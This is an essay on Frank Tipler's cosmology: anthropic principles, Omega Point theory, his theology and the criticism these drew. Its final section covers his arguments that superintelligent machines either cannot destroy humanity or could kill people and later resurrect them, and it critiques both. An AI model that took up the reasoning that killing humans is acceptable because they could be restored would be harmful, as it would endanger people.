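At the end of the 1980 paper, Tipler borrowed an idea from John Wheeler. Wheeler had in mind closed universes, and a closed universe much smaller than ours would have recollapsed before life could evolve. The universe must therefore contain some 10²⁰ stars to produce even one intelligent species, and we should not be surprised if it has produced only one. In *Physics Today*, the astronomer Charles Whitney compared this reasoning to that of a man who drills 250 feet for a drink of water and then tells his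 neighbour that there is none to spare. Whitney was right that a universe old enough for one species has room for many. Wheeler's idea shows only that the number of stars is not evidence that other intelligent species exist.

This kind of reasoning, which infers properties of the universe from the existence of observers, is called anthropic. It became the subject of Tipler's work with John Barrow (1952–2020), an English cosmologist who took his doctorate at Oxford under Dennis Sciama, later Tipler's host there. Barrow and Tipler had been writing together since 1978, at first about singularities. Their first book on anthropic reasoning was the French-language *L'Homme et le cosmos* (1984), written with the science journalist Marie-Odile Monchicourt. Barrow was by then at the University of Sussex, which Tipler visited in 1985.

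They also asked whether a closed universe must recollapse, as textbooks commonly stated. Their 1985 paper, *Closed Universes: Their Future Evolution and Final State*, tied the answer to the shape of space. A universe that recollapses everywhere has a moment of greatest expansion, and if energy is never negative, space at that moment cannot be negatively curved. Most closed shapes do not allow such a moment, but the three-sphere does.

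Gregory Galloway joined them for *The Closed-Universe Recollapse Conjecture* (1986), which showed that even a three-sphere can expand forever while gravity attracts. The simplest case is a universe that is the same everywhere and in every direction. If a is its radius and ρ its density, and c = 1, Einstein's equations give

(da/dt)² = (8πG/3) ρa² − 1.

A closed Friedmann universe stops expanding only if ρa², its density times the square of its scale factor, falls to 3/(8πG). Ordinary dust thins out as 1/a³, so ρa² falls as 1/a and the universe must eventually contract. Matter under a tension of one third of its density thins out only as 1/a², which keeps ρa² constant. With enough of this matter, the expansion never stops, even if some added dust makes gravity attractive. Barrow, Galloway and Tipler proved that a closed Friedmann universe recollapses if pressure is never negative and the matter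 meets two further conditions. For less regular universes they only conjectured recollapse, which Xue-feng Lin and Robert Wald proved in 1989 for one family that expands at different rates in different directions. The theorem does not settle the fate of the actual universe, because its accelerating expansion requires negative pressure.

### Three anthropic principles

The main product of the collaboration was *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), a book of 706 pages with a foreword by Wheeler. A former doctoral student of Barrow's, in *Life as a Condition of Cosmology* (2015), calls it the definitive text on its subject. The physicist Brandon Carter had named the weak and strong anthropic principles in 1974. Barrow and Tipler restated both and added a third:

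- **Weak:** the values that we observe for physical and cosmological quantities are not all equally probable. They are restricted by two requirements: that there are places where carbon-based life can evolve, and that the universe is old enough for it to have done so already.
- **Strong:** the universe must have properties that allow life to develop in it at some stage of its history.
- **Final:** intelligent information processing must come into existence in the universe and, once it has done so, will never die out.

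The age of the universe shows how the three principles differ. Stars must live and die before there is any carbon, and evolution then takes billions of years more, so nobody could have observed the universe when it was a million years old. Under the weak principle, this explains why we find it to be billions of years old, but nothing had to turn out this way. Under the strong principle, a universe that recollapsed after a million years could not have existed. Under the final principle, even a universe that lasts long enough to produce intelligence is impossible if that intelligence later dies out.

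The weak principle is a rule for interpreting evidence, and almost nobody disputes it. The other two make claims about what can exist, and neither follows from the weak one. Tipler described the difference in terms of many worlds. If the strong principle holds, only universes that allow us to evolve exist, but if our existence is merely a selection effect, all possible universes probably exist.

The final principle also depends on a different definition of life. Barrow and Tipler defined a living thing as one that encodes information which natural selection preserves. A bacterium qualifies because its genes carry instructions for surviving and copying itself, and variants with worse instructions disappear. The definition doesn't require carbon or cells, so a von Neumann probe whose design persists because it copies itself well would also be alive. The final principle would fail without this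 definition, because Barrow and Tipler concluded that organic life is doomed, either by cold and the decay of protons in a universe that expands forever or by heat in one that recollapses, and that only machines might continue. The definition is so broad that Tipler later accepted that cars are alive, since they reproduce with human help and compete for survival in the market.

### The exchange with Martin Gardner

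Martin Gardner, an American writer on mathematics and critic of pseudoscience, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in May 1986. His title, *WAP, SAP, PAP, & FAP*, used the initials of the three principles and of Wheeler's participatory principle, which holds that observers are needed to bring the universe into being. He proposed renaming the final anthropic principle the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle", or CRAP.

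Gardner thought the weak principle trivial and unable to make testable predictions. He also cited the physicist Heinz Pagels's criticism of an anthropic explanation of why the universe looks the same in every direction. Pagels thought it explained nothing, whereas inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion just after the Big Bang, supplies a mechanism. Barrow and Tipler agreed with the critics on this case. Gardner regarded intelligent machines as fantasy, and he answered the argument about aliens by quoting the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

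Tipler's reply appeared in The New York Review of Books that December. He wrote that the absence of aliens from the solar system is a fact, and so counts as evidence about them. He cited an inequality of Carter's as a prediction of the weak principle. Suppose that the evolution of intelligence requires n steps, each so improbable that it would normally take far longer than the Earth remains habitable. On the rare planets where all n happen in time, they tend to divide the habitable period into n + 1 roughly equal parts, the last of which comes after intelligence evolves. If reaching our present state took 4.5 billion years, the Earth should remain habitable for about 4.5/n billion years more, or 900 million years if there were five steps and 90 million if there were fifty.

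That relation is not obvious, so it answers the charge of triviality. It is weaker as a test, because biologists have no agreed way to count the steps. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues (2025) have forcefully challenged the assumption that there were such steps.

Tipler weakened the final anthropic principle without saying so. He wrote that it "merely hypothesizes" that the laws of physics permit intelligent life to continue forever, while the book's definition requires that life actually does so. Whether the laws permit it is a reasonable question for physics. He also reminded Gardner that the book called the principle "quite speculative". The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly called it "pure speculation" in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) and objected that the word "principle" gives it undeserved standing.

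Tipler went on to argue that a universe obeying the final anthropic principle must end in a single point, the Omega Point, and that life there would be omnipotent, omniscient and omnipresent. Gardner replied in print that he was "speechless."

Tipler signed the letter alone. In it he writes "I" when he argues against aliens and "we" when he defends the rest of the book. This fits their earlier publications. Tipler had made the case against extraterrestrials, and the book's wording of the weak principle closely follows a definition Barrow published in 1983. They co-wrote a *Nature* article on action principles in physics in 1988. Barrow was also interested in religion. He belonged to the United Reformed Church and in 2006 won the Templeton Prize, which honours work on spiritual questions. But he did not join Tipler in the theology, and Tipler wrote *The Physics of Immortality* and *The Physics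 of Christianity* without him.

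## The Omega Point, Christianity and superintelligence, from 1986

Barrow and Tipler's final anthropic principle requires that intelligent life never die out. In his 1986 paper *Cosmological Limits on Computation*, Tipler examined what kind of universe would allow this. In *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?* (2024), an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he says he got the idea from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had asked in 1979 how life could last forever in a universe that always expands. Tipler asked the same question about a closed universe that ends in a singularity. He first presented his answer as a hypothesis. After astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, he presented it as a consequence of known physical laws.

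### Infinite life in a finite time

Because Tipler treats life as information processing, he can define exactly what it would mean for life to last forever. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler sets three conditions:

- Information processing continues until the end of time along at least one path through spacetime.
- The region that can send signals to this path processes an infinite amount of information between now and the end.
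- The amount of information stored in that region grows without limit.

The second condition excludes any result that could never reach the path, because life is a form of organisation and its parts must stay in contact. The third excludes endless repetition, which a computer with finite memory could not avoid if it ran forever.

A recollapsing universe lasts for only a finite time by the clock, so the processing must speed up without limit. Storing a bit of information irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature T. If P is the available power, the number of bits that life can store before the end is at most proportional to

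∫ (P/T) dt.

The temperature rises to infinity as the universe collapses, so the power must rise even faster. Tipler calculated that storage capacity can grow roughly as 1/t, where t is the time left. Capacity then doubles as the time left falls from one second to half a second, doubles again by a quarter of a second, and so on without end. Tipler measures the length of a life by the number of its thoughts, so he counts such a life as infinite.

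The power comes from the universe collapsing unevenly. Shrinking space compresses light waves, which makes radiation hotter. If space shrinks faster in one direction than in the others, the radiation travelling that way becomes hotter than the rest, and a heat engine can run on the difference. The energy ultimately comes from gravity. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, Tipler explains that the total energy of a closed universe is always zero, so as the collapse drives the negative gravitational energy towards minus infinity, the positive energy available to life grows without limit.

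Uneven collapse also lets life throughout the universe stay in contact. Most closed universes develop event horizons, boundaries beyond which signals can never reach a given observer. But if space shrinks about seventyfold in one direction while keeping its size in the other two, light has time to travel once around the universe in that direction. If the collapse then switches to each of the other directions in turn, and the cycle never stops, every place can exchange signals with every other until the end. Charles Misner had proposed such a sequence for the beginning of the universe, but dropped it because it is extremely improbable. Tipler argued that life would deliberately bring it about during the collapse. Small pushes can have very large effects because the collapse is chaotic, but life must fill the whole universe before it can steer the collapse.

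Roger Penrose had defined each point on the edge of spacetime by the set of events that can send signals to it. Without event horizons, every path can receive signals from everywhere, so all paths end at the same point. Tipler called this the Omega Point, a term he took from the French thinker Teilhard de Chardin. He considered life there omnipresent because it fills the universe, omnipotent because it controls all matter and energy, and omniscient because it stores infinite information. The argument for omniscience is weak, since infinite information can still be incomplete, just as an endless list of even numbers contains no odd ones.

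### Pannenberg, Moravec and the resurrection of the dead

Tipler presented the theory to theologians in Chicago in November 1988, at a symposium on the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg. Pannenberg taught that God's rule belongs to the future, so that in a restricted sense God "does not yet exist". He had asked scientists how the Christian expectation of an end of the world could fit a universe that will last for billions of years. In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) offered a God who exists mainly at the end of time. Pannenberg was enthusiastic. A reviewer for Internet Infidels, who doubts that the theory is coherent, attributes his enthusiasm to confusion. Birtel, in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*, was more sympathetic and examined the critics' arguments as well as Tipler's.

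In autumn 1990 Tipler's students at Tulane held an Omega Point Colloquium. The visitors included the atheist philosopher Antony Flew and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had argued in *Mind Children* that machines would succeed humanity and could bring back the dead as simulations. Tipler held the same view, and claimed that a perfect emulation of a person is that person because no test could tell them apart.

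The information needed might survive in light, since light from everyone who has ever lived eventually reaches the Omega Point. Tipler admitted he had ignored how matter along its path could scramble it, but he had a fallback that needs no records. Jacob Bekenstein had shown that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. For a human body the limit is about 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits, which allows roughly 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ different states. A large enough computer could emulate them all, including everyone who has died. Emulating every possible state of the visible universe would take 10 to the power 10¹²³ bits. If capacity grows as 1/t, where t is the time left in seconds, the computer reaches this size when t is about one divided by that number. Moravec and Tipler both thought a less exact copy would be good enough, and Moravec expected the resurrection before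 machines had filled the Milky Way.

Physicists do not trust general relativity for times shorter than about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, the Planck time, when quantum effects on gravity should become important. In John Wheeler's quantum version of the Omega Point, evolution stops at the Planck time. Tipler noted that this version therefore lacks every property that depends on infinity. In response to this difficulty, he told Horgan that Wheeler, Richard Feynman and others solved quantum gravity in the 1960s, and that classical physics works arbitrarily close to the singularity in a nearly flat universe. In *More dangerous than nonsense*, a review of Tipler's next book, the physicist Krauss (2007) denied that anyone has a consistent theory of quantum gravity.

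Flew objected that a replica made after someone's death is a different person, and that punishing it for the dead person's sins would be as unfair as punishing one identical twin for what the other did. Tipler answered that identical twins have different memories, and that the law already treats copies of a computer program as the same program. This answer works only if there is a single copy. Tipler allowed that the Omega Point might run several simulations of the same individual, and these would soon lead different lives. They could not all be the person who died, unless that person had somehow become many.

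In 1989 Tipler wrote that he could not say whether the Omega Point would want to raise the dead, although he thought the drive for total knowledge made it likely. In 1994 he argued that it would, because survival near the end of the universe would demand cooperation, which usually goes with altruism, and because granting humans eternal life would take only a tiny share of the resources available by then. The argument about resources shows that resurrection would be easy, but a future mind might still have no interest in it.

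### The predictions of 1994

George Ellis, who had written the standard text on global general relativity with Hawking, is among the colleagues Tipler thanks in *The Physics of Immortality*. Ellis reviewed the book in *Nature* in 1994, calling it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" and the product of an imagination free of normal scientific discipline. Tipler has always answered this kind of charge by saying that his theory makes predictions that could turn out to be false, and most of those he published in 1994 did turn out to be false.

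| Quantity | Prediction in 1994 | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the top quark | 185 ± 20 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| Mass of the Higgs boson | 220 ± 20 GeV | about 125 GeV |
| Hubble constant, the present rate of expansion | at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | 67 to 74 |
| Spectrum of early density variations | exactly scale-invariant (exponent 1) | exponent about 0.97 |
| Fate of the universe | recollapse | expansion now accelerating |

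The top quark's mass is the one clear success among Tipler's predictions, but a modest one. By his own account, experiments had already confined it to between about 110 and 200 GeV, and his prediction covered two-fifths of that range. The prediction also came from the same calculation as the Higgs mass. Molecules cannot survive the heat of a collapsing universe, so life would have to move its information from matter into waves that fill the universe. Tipler thought life could use the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, to slow the collapse during the transfer. This would work best with the heaviest Higgs boson that the Standard Model of particle physics allows, and that requirement fixed both masses. Since the Higgs prediction was wrong by nearly five times its stated margin, the top quark result is weak evidence for his theory.

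Tipler has since conceded most of this. He told Horgan that most of his predictions failed because he had "stupidly" placed the period of acceleration in the contracting phase of the universe, and called this the worst mistake of his life. That placement had required a special link between the Higgs field and gravity, which he now calls nonsense.

In 1994 Tipler was not yet a believer. He wrote in the preface that he began his career as "a convinced atheist", and in a note to the 1989 article that he still considered himself one. In the book he wrote that he did "not yet even believe in the Omega Point", because its only support was its beauty, but that he would become a theist if experiments confirmed it. In a section called "Why I Am Not a Christian", he argued that the reports of Jesus's resurrection are too weak to outweigh the fact that the dead do not rise. He compared them to the reports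 of N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists reported in more than a hundred papers. He allowed that if the resurrection turned out to be essential for the existence of the Omega Point, it would follow from physics and would no longer be a miracle.

### From hypothesis to proof

The 1994 theory assumed that life survives to the end of time and asked what follows. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, first published in 2003, Tipler claims to prove that life must survive. The argument runs as follows:

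- Black holes exist, and in a universe that expanded forever they would evaporate completely.
- Complete evaporation would violate unitarity, the rule of quantum mechanics that the present state of the universe determines its past and future states uniquely. The universe must therefore recollapse first.
- If the final singularity had event horizons, Bekenstein's limit would force the information in the universe, and so its entropy, down to zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids this, so there are no horizons and the universe ends in an Omega Point.
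- Without life to steer it, a universe without horizons would be infinitely improbable, and the second law forbids evolution towards improbable states. Life must therefore be present until the end.

At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees objected to the second step, saying that he and many other physicists did not accept Hawking's argument that evaporation violates unitarity. Tipler replied that they must still explain how information gets out of a black hole, and that every explanation except his requires new laws of physics. But Hawking gave up the argument in 2004, and many physicists now expect the escaping radiation to carry the information away. In that case, black holes can evaporate completely without breaking any law, and the universe need not recollapse. Hawking's calculation was also an approximation that treats gravity classically, so a conflict with unitarity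 may show only that the approximation fails. Krauss complained more generally that Tipler uses scientific approximations as if they were valid everywhere.

The last step assumes what Tipler set out to prove. He says that he does not assume life's survival, but he calls a universe without horizons probable because life needs such a universe to survive. That makes it probable only if life does survive. Adding life also does not make an improbable state of the whole universe consistent with the second law, because living things create order by passing disorder to their surroundings, and the universe has no surroundings.

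Accelerating expansion is the most direct evidence against recollapse. The theory's most prominent supporter, the quantum computing pioneer David Deutsch, adopted the Omega Point cosmology in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) because he held that physics must allow a universal computer with unlimited time and memory. He rejected the theology, pointing out that people living near the end would not have created the universe and could not work miracles today. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he gave up the cosmology as well, because observations of accelerating expansion had ruled it out.

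Tipler replies that life will stop the acceleration. On his account, the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and this excess keeps the Higgs field slightly above its lowest energy. The small surplus of energy drives the acceleration. He expects future civilisations to learn to convert matter completely into energy, since hydrogen fusion releases only 0.7 per cent of its mass as energy. As they use up the matter, the Higgs field will settle to its lowest energy and the expansion will stop.

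No observation supports this link between matter and dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. Krauss objects that nobody knows what dark energy is or why there is more matter than antimatter. The proposal also contradicts Tipler's 1981 argument that there are no other civilisations in the universe. The matter has to disappear everywhere, but because of the acceleration our descendants can never travel beyond about 10 billion light years. The proposal therefore requires other civilisations, about one in each region of that size, to do the same work independently.

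Recent measurements have reopened the question of dark energy but have not settled it in Tipler's favour. In March 2025 the team running the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which supernova data the team included, and physicists usually require five before claiming a discovery. Weakening alone would not make the universe recollapse. Dark energy would have to become attractive or, in a closed universe, thin out faster than the inverse square of the scale factor. An early collapse would not help Tipler either, because his theory requires life to spread through the whole universe first, and he expected the collapse to begin about 10¹⁸ years in the future.

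### *The Physics of Christianity*

By 2007 Tipler was Christian. *Frank J Tipler the Singularity is Inevitable*, Singularity Weblog's introduction to an interview with him, describes his path from Christian fundamentalism through agnosticism and atheism back to theism and Christianity. In *The Physics of Christianity* (2007), he offered physical explanations for Christian miracles and for the image on the Turin shroud.

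Tipler's account of the resurrection relies on a possibility he had left open in 1994. As Krauss summarises it, the atoms of Jesus's body decayed into neutrinos and antineutrinos, which later turned back into atoms and restored him. The Standard Model allows protons and neutrons to decay, but Tipler accepted that this would normally take at least 10⁵⁰ times the age of the universe. He argued that the resurrection must nevertheless have happened, however improbable it was beforehand, because our universe exists and could not exist without it.

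That inference is logically valid, because if one event is impossible without another, observing the first proves the second. But it depends on the premise that no universe like ours could exist without the resurrection of one man, and the laws Tipler relies on contain nothing about him. The historical evidence had not improved since 1994 either. Krauss believed that Tipler was honest and had not meant to distort the physics, but could not think of a more extreme case of uncritical argument by a professional scientist. He thought the book was more dangerous than nonsense because its sound passages and Tipler's record would persuade readers that the rest was physics too.

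### Machines that could not destroy us

The technological singularity is the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and then improve themselves. After the philosopher David Chalmers published an analysis of the idea in 2010, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited responses. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, Tipler (2012) claimed that physics guarantees that the singularity will happen and that it will be good.

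Tipler argues that superhuman machines are inevitable because life must steer the universe's collapse to reach the Omega Point, and humans cannot survive the heat. This argument has every weakness of the earlier Omega Point proof. Even if that proof were sound, it would require only that such machines exist at some time before the end of the universe.

The singularity is good, in Tipler's view, because no life of any kind can survive without it. He had never regarded the end of our species as a tragedy in itself. In 1994 Tipler wrote that eternal progress logically requires *Homo sapiens* to die out, and that what matters is thinking and feeling, whatever body does it. In *From 2100 to the End of Time*, he expected "human downloads", people copied into computers, to inherit the stars because ordinary humans are so poorly suited to space. But he also argued in 2012 that intelligent machines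 could not destroy humanity even if they wanted to. The reasoning has four steps:

- Richard Feynman described science as a practice that demands complete honesty, including about whatever might prove you wrong. These demands are moral commands.
- Feynman's description applies to rational thought in general, and so rationality contains an ethical system.
- A machine with human-level intelligence must be rational, so it must contain this system too.
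- Honesty requires other rational beings to be honest with. Destroying them would violate the system, so the machine will not do it.

Tipler concluded that the distinction between facts and values is "nonsense". His argument does not establish this, because Feynman's rules tell people what to do if they want to discover the truth. A machine with a different goal has a reason to follow them only where accurate beliefs help it achieve that goal. Honesty also includes both following the evidence oneself and telling others the truth. Rationality may demand the first, but a machine can weigh evidence carefully and still lie, as a skilled fraudster does.

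Tipler supported the third step by saying that a computer program is a series of imperative sentences. But an instruction to add two numbers is imperative only in grammar and contains no moral command. In the comments on *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity* (lukeprog, 2012), a LessWrong post, Gwern asked where the morality was in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it receives. Another commenter pointed out that humans kill each other. If Tipler answers that killers are not fully rational, then people should fear a machine that is capable but irrational. The last step protects only some rational beings, which could be other machines rather than humans.

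In 2024 Tipler gave Horgan a different answer, saying that he expects human-level AI by 2030 and that superhuman machines "could exterminate humanity if they wished". He was not worried, because the machines would know that they could resurrect everyone later and would think of killing us as putting us "on ice". He added that anyone able to resurrect a person they have killed has a moral duty to do so. This reassurance depends entirely on the Omega Point. If the universe keeps expanding, nobody will be resurrected, but a machine that shared Tipler's belief would still have one less reason not to kill.
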